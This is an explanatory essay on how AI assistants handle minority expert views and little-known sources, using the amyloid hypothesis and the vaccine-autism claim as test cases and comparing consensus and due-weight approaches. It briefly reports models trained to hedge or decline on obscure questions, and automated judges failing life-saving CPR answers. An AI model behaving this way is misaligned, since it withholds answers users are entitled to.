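# How AI assistants should present minority expert views and little-known sources

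## From a page of links to one written answer

AI assistants are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are among the most widely used. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing. Many assistants can also search the web. In AI search, a system searches the web for a user and writes one answer from what it finds, usually with links.

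For three decades, people looked things up with search engines that returned a ranked list of about ten web pages, each with a snippet copied from the page, and left the user to open some of them. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) describes how newer systems differ. They can answer from what the model already knows and draw on tens of pages at once, and they turn what they find into new text instead of showing it verbatim.

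Search engines also selected what people read, since they ranked pages mainly by relevance and authority, and users rarely looked past the first ten results, often not past the first three. But the pages kept their authors' own words, so readers could see when two of them disagreed, and could go further down the list if they distrusted the top result. When an assistant writes a single answer, it picks the views, merges the ones that look alike and puts what is left into its own words. It may or may not include a phrase such as "some researchers dispute this", and the tone of that phrase can suggest a serious debate or a handful of cranks.

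Credible experts sometimes hold views that most of their field disagrees with, and some good sources have almost no readers. If an assistant leaves these views and sources out of its answer, the user has no further search results to scroll through to find them.

### How many people get answers this way

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI had reported earlier, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, that use of search had nearly tripled in a year. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before. Weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable. In the United States, the measurement firm Comscore put ChatGPT's share of prompts across seven assistants at 50% in June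 2026 and Gemini's at 30%, but did not disclose the size of its panels.

Google Search now writes answers too. For some searches, it places a short summary, called an AI Overview, above the links. It also offers AI Mode, in which users converse with a Gemini model that can search. In July, Google's chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users.

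During 2026 Google made these written answers more central to Search. In May it redesigned the search box for the first time in more than 25 years, replaced the default model and introduced agents that keep searching in the background, according to PPC Land (2026). The new box expands to fit long questions and accepts pictures, videos and files. Liz Reid, who runs Search, said people want "a mix of both" AI and the web (GBH, 2026). Critics in the same report objected that a chatbot tends to return a summary with only a few links, and that users would find it harder to tell where information came from.

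By July Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. In November it made a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode for all users and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). The same month it began gradually replacing the "Google Search" button on its desktop homepage with Gemini controls, according to *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button* (Mehta, 2026). *Google spent months pushing AI mode* (Steele, 2026) described one small sign of movement the other way, a user's screenshot of Google Search without AI Mode in a private browsing window. Nobody outside Google knew what the test was for.

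### How a system makes an answer

Products differ in detail, and their makers publish only part of how they work, but they follow roughly the same steps to produce an answer. A view or a source can drop out at any step.

A language model's memory is what it can say from training alone, without fetching anything. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more likely next time. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rarely documented facts, explains why this favours whatever people write about most. If a fact f makes up a share p(f) of the training text, the expected adjustment it causes is proportional to p(f). A fact that appears a thousand times less often than another therefore causes about a thousandth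 of the adjustment, and updates from more common material can overwrite it. The model can often lower its error on a rare fact by predicting something typical. The review gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because most people there were.

Later stages of training can make this worse. Developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and as Badhe and colleagues describe, a model may learn to hedge or decline on obscure questions because training penalizes a wrong answer more than a vague one. A view can thus be lost because few people wrote about it, or remain in the model's weights but rarely appear in its answers. Larger models lose fewer of these views. But how well a model remembers a claim depends on how often people repeat it, which is a poor guide to how many experts believe it. A model may therefore remember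 a popular error better than a sound paper that few people have read.

Next the system either searches or answers from memory. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the systems differed widely. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could choose whether to search, cited a median of zero links, compared with nine for Google's AI Overviews. On 249 questions about the capitals of countries and territories, GPT-4o with optional search never searched and got every one right, while Perplexity's Sonar searched every time and retrieved almost nine pages per question. Answering from memory worked less well for news. When asked how the boxer Ricky Hatton had died, the same GPT-4o system said he was alive. A system that doesn't search can't use any source that is too new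 or too rare to be in the model's memory.

A system that does search usually first rewrites the user's question as one or more queries. Suppose a user asks whether amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in the brain, is really the cause of Alzheimer's disease. A query such as "amyloid Alzheimer's cause" loses the doubt expressed by "really". A researcher who thinks that infections set off the disease may never use the word "amyloid" in a title, so the search can miss that view if no query contains its vocabulary.

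Retrieval is the step in which a system fetches documents to use in its answer. A source is left out if it is not in the search index, if its site blocks the system's crawler, or if it ranks too low. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, AI Overviews that drew on more than 30 pages tended to answer open-ended questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace, while those that drew on two or fewer mostly answered short factual ones. A disputed question phrased as a simple factual one may therefore be answered from only a few pages. Results also change over time. When the researchers repeated their queries two months apart, only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search.

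The system selects passages from the documents, since it can seldom use them all in full. It scores passages for how well they fit the query and keeps the highest-scoring ones. A review article may state the usual view in its abstract and the main objection eight pages later. If the system keeps only the abstract, it loses the objection even though the article is still among its sources. The selected passages may also contradict one another, and researchers have tested which ones models then follow.

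The model then writes the answer word by word. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and many systems discard the unlikely ones before choosing. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. Suppose that after "The main cause of Alzheimer's disease is", a model gives 92% to "amyloid", 5% to "tau" (another protein) and 3% to everything else. With a threshold of 90%, the system keeps only "amyloid", so no answer names tau at that point, however many people ask. The model may still mention tau a sentence later, but only if the text so far makes that likely enough.

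When an assistant writes a single answer, it can also merge distinct views, turning three groups with different objections into "some critics". The answer can change when the question is repeated, too. Kirsten and colleagues asked models questions that called for yes, no or neither, and in up to 27% of cases the answer changed within five minutes, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

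The last step is citation, in which the system links its statements to sources. A page can influence the answer without being linked, or the system can link to a better-known page with the same content instead. The reader then sees the view without its original source. Modest losses at each step add up. If a source had an 80% chance of getting through each of six independent steps, it would reach the reader about 26% of the time.

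### Rare views and rarely read sources

An expert consensus is a conclusion that nearly all qualified researchers on a question accept. A minority expert position is a view that a small share of those researchers hold and support with evidence their colleagues think is worth answering. A fringe position is a view that nearly all qualified researchers reject and no longer seriously consider. The difference between a minority position and a fringe one depends both on how many researchers hold it and on whether other researchers still think the argument needs a reply.

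A long-tail source is a site or publication that people rarely visit, link to or cite, whatever its quality. The name comes from the graph of audience against rank, which has a few huge sites at one end and a long, low run of small ones at the other. How many people read a source is separate from how many experts agree with it. A rural hospital's leaflet on childhood vaccines may have a dozen readers a month and still state the expert consensus accurately, while *The Lancet*, one of the most cited medical journals, published the 1998 paper that set off the scare over vaccines and autism.

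An assistant could therefore cite hundreds of obscure sites and repeat the same conclusion from all of them, or give a fair account of a minority position using only famous journals. Kirsten and colleagues found some evidence that AI systems can draw on different sources without adding much different content. On average, 53% of the web domains behind an AI Overview were absent from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, yet AI systems often covered about the same range of topics as ordinary search did.

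### Two questions, one of them open

Is amyloid the main cause of Alzheimer's disease? Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that collects in plaques between brain cells. The amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, holds that this build-up starts the disease and that the other damage, including tangles of the protein tau inside the cells, follows from it. Genetic evidence strongly supports the hypothesis. Rare mutations that change how the body makes amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's in middle age or earlier, and people with Down syndrome, who carry an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta is cut from, very often develop plaques and dementia.

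Drug trials support both camps to a degree. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 1,795 people received either an antibody that clears amyloid or a placebo for 18 months. Decline was 27% slower with the drug, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Defenders of the hypothesis take this as proof that removing amyloid changes the course of the disease, while sceptics reply that removing a main cause should slow decline more than that. Defenders usually answer that treatment came too late. *Safety and Efficacy of Long-Term Gantenerumab Treatment in Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer's Disease* (Bateman and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation in people with inherited Alzheimer's. Among those who had taken an amyloid-clearing drug longest, starting before they had symptoms, the risk of developing symptoms was roughly half that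 of the comparison group, but the range of uncertainty just included no effect.

Sceptics also point out that many old people have plaques and think clearly, that tau tracks symptoms more closely than plaques do, and that a long series of earlier amyloid drugs failed. Kepp and colleagues (2023) collected such objections in *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, published in the neurology journal *Brain*. Most researchers in the field think amyloid plays an important early role. The experts who deny that it is the main cause are a minority, but they publish in leading journals and get replies there.

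The evidence consistently indicates that vaccines do not cause autism. A 1998 *Lancet* paper describing 12 children suggested a link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but the journal retracted it in 2010. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found no higher risk among the vaccinated, including those with an autistic sibling. After suspicion moved to the aluminium salts in other vaccines, *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson et al., 2025) studied 1.2 million Danish children and also found no increase in autism. In December 2025, the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reported on 31 studies from the previous 15 years and reaffirmed that there is no causal link.

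No study can rule out an effect too small to detect, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention relied on that point when it rewrote its autism page in 2025. But researchers in the field do not consider a link between vaccines and autism a serious possibility. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a fringe position with a large public following, so it will appear often in an assistant's training text and in users' questions.

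There are four competing views on how an assistant should handle questions like these. The first is that it should state the expert consensus plainly wherever there is one, because most users cannot judge the dissent and many would overrate it. The second is that it should give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, so amyloid's critics would get a paragraph and the vaccine claim would get a line or nothing. The third, more permissive view is that it should present the dissenters' best evidence and let users weigh it themselves. The fourth is that we should judge the millions of answers people receive as a whole, rather than any single answer, by whether they keep a healthy range of claims and sources in circulation.

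## The case for stating the expert consensus

If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an assistant that states the expert consensus says no and gives the main evidence. It mentions dissenters only to say that researchers have tested and rejected their claim, without laying out their arguments. The case for answering this way starts from how poorly people without training can judge a technical dispute.

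### What a layperson can judge

A novice who hears two experts contradict each other has to choose between them without being able to check either. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, ratings and credentials, signs of bias or a financial interest, and each expert's track record.

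When an assistant lays out both sides, it supplies arguments that are hard for a novice to use. Suppose a parent reads that aluminium from a vaccine can reach an infant's brain, and then that the amount is too small to matter. The parent can understand both claims but has no way to check them. As Goldman points out, a novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and doesn't know what objections a specialist would raise. He thinks novices can learn something from how a debate goes, for instance when one expert answers every point and the other answers none. However, a well-coached speaker can look better informed than a good scientist. An assistant's written answer also removes much of the evidence a debate would provide, because one model writes both sides in the same fluent prose.

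An assistant can pass on the other kinds of evidence more easily. It can tell a user in one sentence that a drug's maker paid for a trial, which is useful to know. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who found in 1999 that 38% of non-profit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence, since anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. But few medical disputes have such a visible outcome, so a user who asks about one depends heavily on knowing what other experts think.

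The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, advises laypeople to suspend judgement while experts are divided and to accept a consensus once it has formed, even if a handful of scientists dissent. She argues that laypeople can identify a consensus from reviews of the published research, surveys of qualified researchers and reports by leading scientific bodies. She gives most weight to scientists who publish in the relevant field and much less to people with doctorates in other fields. She would also discount anyone who keeps repeating a claim without responding to a published refutation, which a layperson can notice without understanding the science.

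Anderson tried her method on climate change and found that the first few Google results, and the Wikipedia articles they led to, held everything a person with a high-school education would need to use it. Yet the share of Americans who believed most scientists thought the planet was warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Many people could have checked what scientists thought but didn't. She partly blames news reports that paired the scientific conclusion with a contrary opinion, however weak, because readers reasonably assume that reporters only quote people who have something useful to say. An assistant could check for its users and report the result. If the case for stating the consensus is right, adding a paragraph of dissent would undo much of the benefit.

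Users may also pick their experts for bad reasons. In an experiment that Anderson describes, Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did. This is a good reason to doubt that users who see both sides will weigh them well. It is also a problem for stating the consensus, because a user who distrusts experts with unwelcome findings may also distrust an assistant that repeats those findings.

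### Manufactured doubt and the cost of a mistake

Some dissent exists because somebody paid for it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how American tobacco companies, starting in the 1950s, funded research and publicity that made the link between cigarettes and lung cancer look unsettled. This let the companies delay regulation without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found that some of the scientists involved later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

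An assistant that presents every published objection is easy to exploit. A company that wants to cast doubt on the expert consensus can do so without persuading any researchers, by putting enough text online for models to learn from and search systems to retrieve.

Philosophers have tried to explain what makes such dissent harmful. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, point out that good scientists often want a particular result, and money, so these motives can't by themselves make dissent harmful. They base their account instead on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Since no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that we should demand more evidence that a drug has no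 serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If wrongly calling a drug safe is 99 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, we should call it safe only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99%.

Dissenters can lower that standard without anyone noticing. Bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, resembles the hormone oestrogen. Biddle and Leuschner report that 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, so they were likely to find no harm whether or not the chemical was dangerous.

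According to Biddle and Leuschner, dissent from a hypothesis impedes science when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks the field's established standards; the research protects producers from losses due to a false alarm by exposing the public to harm from a missed danger; and the producers and the endangered public are largely different people.

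They are mainly concerned about harm to research itself. In 2005, the US congressman Joe Barton cited newspaper coverage of a flawed critique when he demanded that the climate scientist Michael Mann hand over computer code, funding records and details of his work. Mann had to get legal advice and lost time he would have spent on science. Defenders of the consensus view extend the argument to the public. An assistant that presents the insensitive-rat studies as the other side of a debate applies the lower standard when informing someone who is deciding what to feed a baby.

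The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that targeting dissent to protect policy is "both misguided and dangerous". One of their concerns is that nobody has a reliable test for harmful dissent, so a campaign against it will also catch or frighten off legitimate critics. Attempts to silence dissenters can also backfire by strengthening the suspicion that scientists have something to hide.

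They also raise a telling objection to the four conditions. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* recounts their observation that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question childhood vaccines, go against the financial interests of drug companies. The conditions about producers therefore miss two of the clearest cases of harmful dissent. This doesn't refute the conditions, which Biddle and Leuschner offered as sufficient, not necessary, but an assistant has little use for a test that can't identify vaccine misinformation.

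The philosopher Boaz Miller proposes fixing this by asking whether accepting the dissent would spread the risks unfairly, whoever benefits. But the two sides can disagree about what the risks are. HIV denialists, for example, believe that the drugs cause the illness, so they think treatment endangers patients. Miller says that in such cases we should go by whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, which he judges partly by the quality of the consensus. The argument from inductive risk is therefore not enough on its own. It can show why an error about vaccines would be serious, but we still need the consensus, or the evidence behind it, to know which answer is wrong.

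Defenders of the consensus view can fairly reply that an assistant silences nobody by leaving an argument out, since the dissenters can still publish. But this reply is weaker for an assistant than for a single newspaper, because leaving out a view has a much larger effect when a billion people use the same few assistants.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Whether users can rely on agreement among experts depends partly on how the experts came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers give a novice no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru alone does.

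He makes the point with probabilities. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of accepting a hypothesis if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A novice who starts at even odds and learns that this expert accepts it should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second expert with the same accuracy reached the same conclusion separately, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one believes, the agreement was certain either way and the odds stay at 4 to 1. For the second opinion to add anything, Goldman requires that

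P(second accepts | first accepts, hypothesis true) > P(second accepts | first accepts, hypothesis false).

Experts don't have to work independently for their agreement to count as evidence. Agreement from someone who has looked hard for flaws in a colleague's argument and found none also satisfies the inequality, because they might have caught a mistake. Suppose such a reader would agree 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 60% if it were false. Their agreement then raises the odds from 4:1 to 6:1, which is less than a separate discovery would add but more than repeating the claim without checking it would.

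A small group can therefore outweigh a big one. A hundred people repeating one leader contribute a factor of 4, while three who worked separately contribute a factor of 64. Goldman concludes that a novice can decide by numbers when almost all experts agree, but often can't when the majority is modest. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that agreement without independence adds nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. But he accepts that going by the numbers alone is often a bad idea.

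In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller objects that scientists depend on one another's results and argue with one another all the time, which usually improves their conclusions. He suggests asking whether knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement, and gives conditions that make this likely. The researchers should mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence. Several kinds of evidence should support the same conclusion, and nobody should ignore or suppress evidence that seems to conflict with it. The people who agree should also be socially diverse, including in who funds them.

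Pressure is another possible explanation for agreement among experts. Soviet biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity risked being sent to the Gulag, so outsiders could learn nothing about heredity from the biologists' agreement with him. Experts can also choose to appear more united than they are. In a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences, leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels of radiation because they worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

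Miller uses a thought experiment to show why the social condition matters even when the evidence looks good. Every study of passive smoking, whatever its method, finds no added risk of lung cancer, but you then learn that tobacco companies supported all of them. You would stop trusting the consensus even though you hadn't found a fault in any single study. Honest researchers can also be wrong together, and most blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid for about thirty years.

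The consensus on vaccines and autism meets these standards well. The two large Danish studies are less independent than they look, since they use the same national registers and share an author. But other researchers have used different methods. In Yokohama, Honda, Shimizu and Rutter (2005) found that autism diagnoses kept rising after Japan stopped giving the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in 1993. Scientists in many countries, with different health systems and funders, have reached the same conclusion.

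An assistant should therefore say that experts agree and explain why. Hawks reports in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, has complained that the public takes "consensus" to mean something like the result of an opinion poll. The communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson adds that opponents can discredit a claim of consensus merely by finding some scientists who disagree. "Studies of well over a million children, by different methods and in several countries, found no link" is harder to attack than "scientists agree".

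Mentioning that a few dissenters exist can help, because a consensus deserves more trust if it has survived open criticism. Miller cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's argument that complete unanimity is suspicious, because coercion or groupthink explains it better than knowledge does.

### Google's rule for health and money

Google used a version of the consensus standard long before AI Overviews. It pays thousands of outside contractors to grade search results, and publishes their instructions as the *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google uses the grades to judge whether changes to its systems improve results, but the grades don't directly affect a page's ranking. In 2025, Google added examples of AI Overviews to the instructions.

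Google's guidelines for raters set a stricter standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. If a page on one of these topics is harmful and contradicts well-established expert consensus, Google asks raters to give it the lowest quality rating. A page telling diabetics to replace insulin with herbs should get that rating even if it looks polished, and so should a page claiming that income tax is voluntary.

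The rule applies only where expert consensus is well established, a limit that is especially important for pages about money. Economists and financial advisers agree that nobody can promise a high return without risk, but they disagree about whether a particular family should pay off its mortgage early or invest. The rule doesn't settle the mortgage question, so raters have to rely on the author's experience and expertise, the site's reputation and, above all, the page's trustworthiness.

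Google also tells raters that some sources are authoritative because of what they are, such as the official government page on getting a passport. That is sensible, since the government decides how people get passports. But it doesn't decide scientific questions, such as what causes autism, and on those an official page deserves trust only insofar as it accurately reports what researchers have found. For many years American health agencies did this well enough that few people had reason to distinguish what the agencies said from what researchers had found.

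### The CDC page of November 2025

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long told the public that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, it replaced that text with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" lacked an evidence base, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. The CDC left the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", at the top with an asterisk, and explained in a note that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

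The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services, justified the change by saying that the website should reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". The page also cited the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and accurate. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change.

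The department's argument has some merit. The best-known studies concern the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which children usually get at about age one, and researchers have done less work on some of the vaccines given in the first months of life. In 2012 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and one of these, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a shortage of studies on a vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism, and the Danish study of aluminium salts, published four months before the CDC's change, covered vaccines given in the first two years of life.

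The demand that studies rule out any possible link is a bigger problem. Miller argues that a standard of evidence is unworkable if it makes a particular result impossible from the start. He describes an industry researcher who fed ladybugs genetically modified corn and saw nearly all of them die after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Requiring proof of zero risk has a similar flaw in the opposite direction, because no number of studies finding no link could satisfy it. By that standard, nobody could say that a vaccine, food or medicine doesn't cause autism.

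Professional bodies objected at once. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link.

In the United States, following the official source and following the experts now gave opposite answers. An assistant told to prefer government health sites would tell a parent that the question was open, while one told to report what nearly all qualified researchers conclude would say no. Google's instructions to its raters contain both ideas, but on a strict reading the consensus standard should take precedence, because a false health claim is untrustworthy even when an authoritative publisher makes it. Software that treats a government web address as a sign of reliability doesn't apply that standard.

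An assistant's answer would also depend on whether it searched for current sources. Without searching, a model would probably repeat the CDC's old position, which appeared many times in its training data, and so be right about vaccines but out of date about the CDC. A model that searched could find the new text within days. To check what the products did, an auditor would need answers saved from before and after November 19, along with the pages each one cited. Researchers have since tested how the new wording affects readers.

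Anderson's method handles this case better than any list of approved websites, since a single agency's statement is only one piece of evidence about what a field believes. An assistant that follows her method would check the statement against research reviews and health bodies in other countries, which don't answer to the same secretary. It would also ask why the advice changed. When an agency revises its advice because of new studies, it can cite them, and other agencies usually follow. Here the secretary had ordered the revision, and the leading expert bodies rejected it.

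### What this view says about vaccines and amyloid

If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant should answer: "No. Large studies in several countries have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates." If the user asks about the CDC, or is likely to have seen its page on the subject, the assistant should add that the agency changed its position in 2025 because the health secretary ordered it to, and that researchers in the field reject the new wording. It should not list the arguments for a link as though researchers still considered them plausible.

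The view that assistants should state the expert consensus is less helpful on whether amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's disease. Most experts give amyloid an important role, but that majority is not a consensus, and their agreement may be partly due to pressure. The journalist Sharon Begley reported in *STAT* in 2019 that scientists with rival theories had struggled for years to get grants and publish in leading journals. An assistant would be wrong to tell users that experts had rejected the critics. It can plainly state what nearly everyone accepts, such as the genetic evidence from inherited cases, but it then has to say that specialists still disagree about the main cause. The view gives no guidance on how much of the answer each side should get.

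## The case for giving each view space in proportion to its support

Under the rule of due weight, a view gets space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. This provides guidance that a bare statement of consensus lacks. An assistant that follows the rule would tell a user what most Alzheimer's researchers think, describe their critics' views more briefly, and leave out ideas that almost nobody in the field defends.

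A reader who can't check the science can still learn from such an answer how opinion in the field is divided, and the assistant doesn't have to decide who is right. It also doesn't have to decide whether a majority is large enough to call a consensus, because the same rule covers a nearly unanimous field and a split one. Since only reliable sources count, a company can't get more space for its claims by repeating them on a thousand web pages.

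### How Wikipedia applies the rule

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have used a version of this rule for more than twenty years. Under the site's policy on neutral point of view, they describe the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, has quoted the policy's explanation that "Wikipedia aims to describe disputes, but not engage in them." Editors measure a view's support by how common it is in reliable sources, not among the public or among themselves. If a poll showed that a third of Americans believed something, editors would not give that belief more space in an article on the science.

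Jimmy Wales, co-founder of Wikipedia, explained in a 2003 email what counts as a significant minority, and the policy still relies on his test, which gives no percentages. If most experts hold a view, it should be easy to find in standard reference works, and if a significant minority holds it, its prominent supporters should be easy to name. A view that only a tiny minority holds doesn't belong on Wikipedia, whether or not it is true, except perhaps in its own article. The critics of the amyloid hypothesis count as a significant minority, since the researchers who set out their objections in *Brain* are easy to name.

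Applying the rule to a view "whether or not it is true" means that some correct views get little or no space. While most doctors still blamed stomach ulcers on acid, an editor following the rule would have given the bacterial explanation at most a line. Wikipedia accepts this because its editors are anonymous volunteers who cannot reliably tell which neglected theory will turn out to be right.

Wikipedia applies stricter rules to fringe theories, which it defines broadly as ideas that depart significantly from the prevailing view in their field. Editors may not make such a theory look more widely accepted than it is. Wikipedia's *Neutrality does not mean relativism* explains that they can discuss it in an article about a mainstream idea only if reliable sources treat the connection between the two seriously. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't discuss modern believers in a flat Earth.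 They have a long article of their own because independent sources have written about them at length. That article describes the belief in detail and makes clear that it is false.

Assistants can apply the same distinction by treating the user's question as the article's title. Someone who asks how vaccines work doesn't need to hear about the claim that they cause autism, but someone who asks where that claim came from should get its history.

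Proportion also applies to views that are far from fringe. *Controversial articles*, a Wikipedia guidance page, gives the example of a political faction that the vast majority of political philosophers criticized and only two supported. Covering those two at length could give them undue weight. Editors also say openly when a view is held by a minority. Wikipedia's *Editors will sometimes be wrong* makes this point against newcomers who think neutrality means passing no judgement at all. The policy warns that a view can get too much weight through depth of detail, placement, pictures and the statements put beside it, as well as through word count. Ten words of dissent carry more weight in the first sentence of an assistant's answer than at the end.

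### Reporting the weight of evidence

Journalists have a similar practice, which Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, described in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (2005). She argued that reporters usually can't tell which of two scientists is right, so they quote both for balance and leave the reader to choose. She asked them to find out which view most of the evidence and expert opinion supports and to tell readers, while still describing the other views. A reporter can do this without working out who is right, by reading reviews and calling researchers who aren't involved in the dispute.

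Maxwell and Jules Boykoff had shown in *Balance as Bias* (2004) that American newspapers rarely gave views on climate change space in proportion to their support. In their sample of 636 articles that four leading papers published between 1988 and 2002, 53% treated two explanations of global warming about equally: that human activity was partly responsible, and that the causes were entirely natural. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasized the human contribution, which is closest to what Dunwoody wanted. About 6% gave only the scientific majority's view, and another 6% stressed the doubts.

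Newspapers and encyclopedias have some protection against giving a view too much or too little space. Readers can complain to an editor, and Wikipedia's volunteers argue about weight on each article's public discussion page. An assistant decides how much space each view gets in seconds, for one person, and nobody else sees the answer.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 27, 2025 version came close to Wikipedia's rule (OpenAI, 2025). It told models to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, to give the strongest arguments for each, and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there was no valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". These were defaults, so a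 user could still ask for a one-sided essay and get it.

OpenAI's wording includes two measures, acceptance among people and support from evidence, but no rule for which takes priority when they differ. Wikipedia avoids that problem by telling editors to rely only on what reliable sources have published.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as when a user asks why vaccines cause autism, which assumes that they do. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the whole Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value could support a proportional answer or a fuller account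 of the dissent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old, though that judgement is about the document as a whole.

In Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution* (version of January 21, 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues ask Claude to give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, they want Claude to say so even if some users dislike the answer, and they warn against false balance. They also accept that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. On politics, Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree".

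Anthropic's constitution has a model separate clear questions from contested ones. The 2025 Model Spec also included guidance on how to divide space among the views on a contested question. On amyloid, a model following the constitution would present both sides but would have to decide how much to say about each.

Models have followed such rules most of the time in the measurements so far. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers, on the premise that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when another copy of that model is the judge. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 test prompts for each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and the rules for Sparrow, an early Google chatbot. The judge marked each response as compliant or not. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76%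 and Google's 64%. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but worse at avoiding political manipulation.

The automated judges sometimes applied a rule too literally. OpenAI had asked its models to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life.

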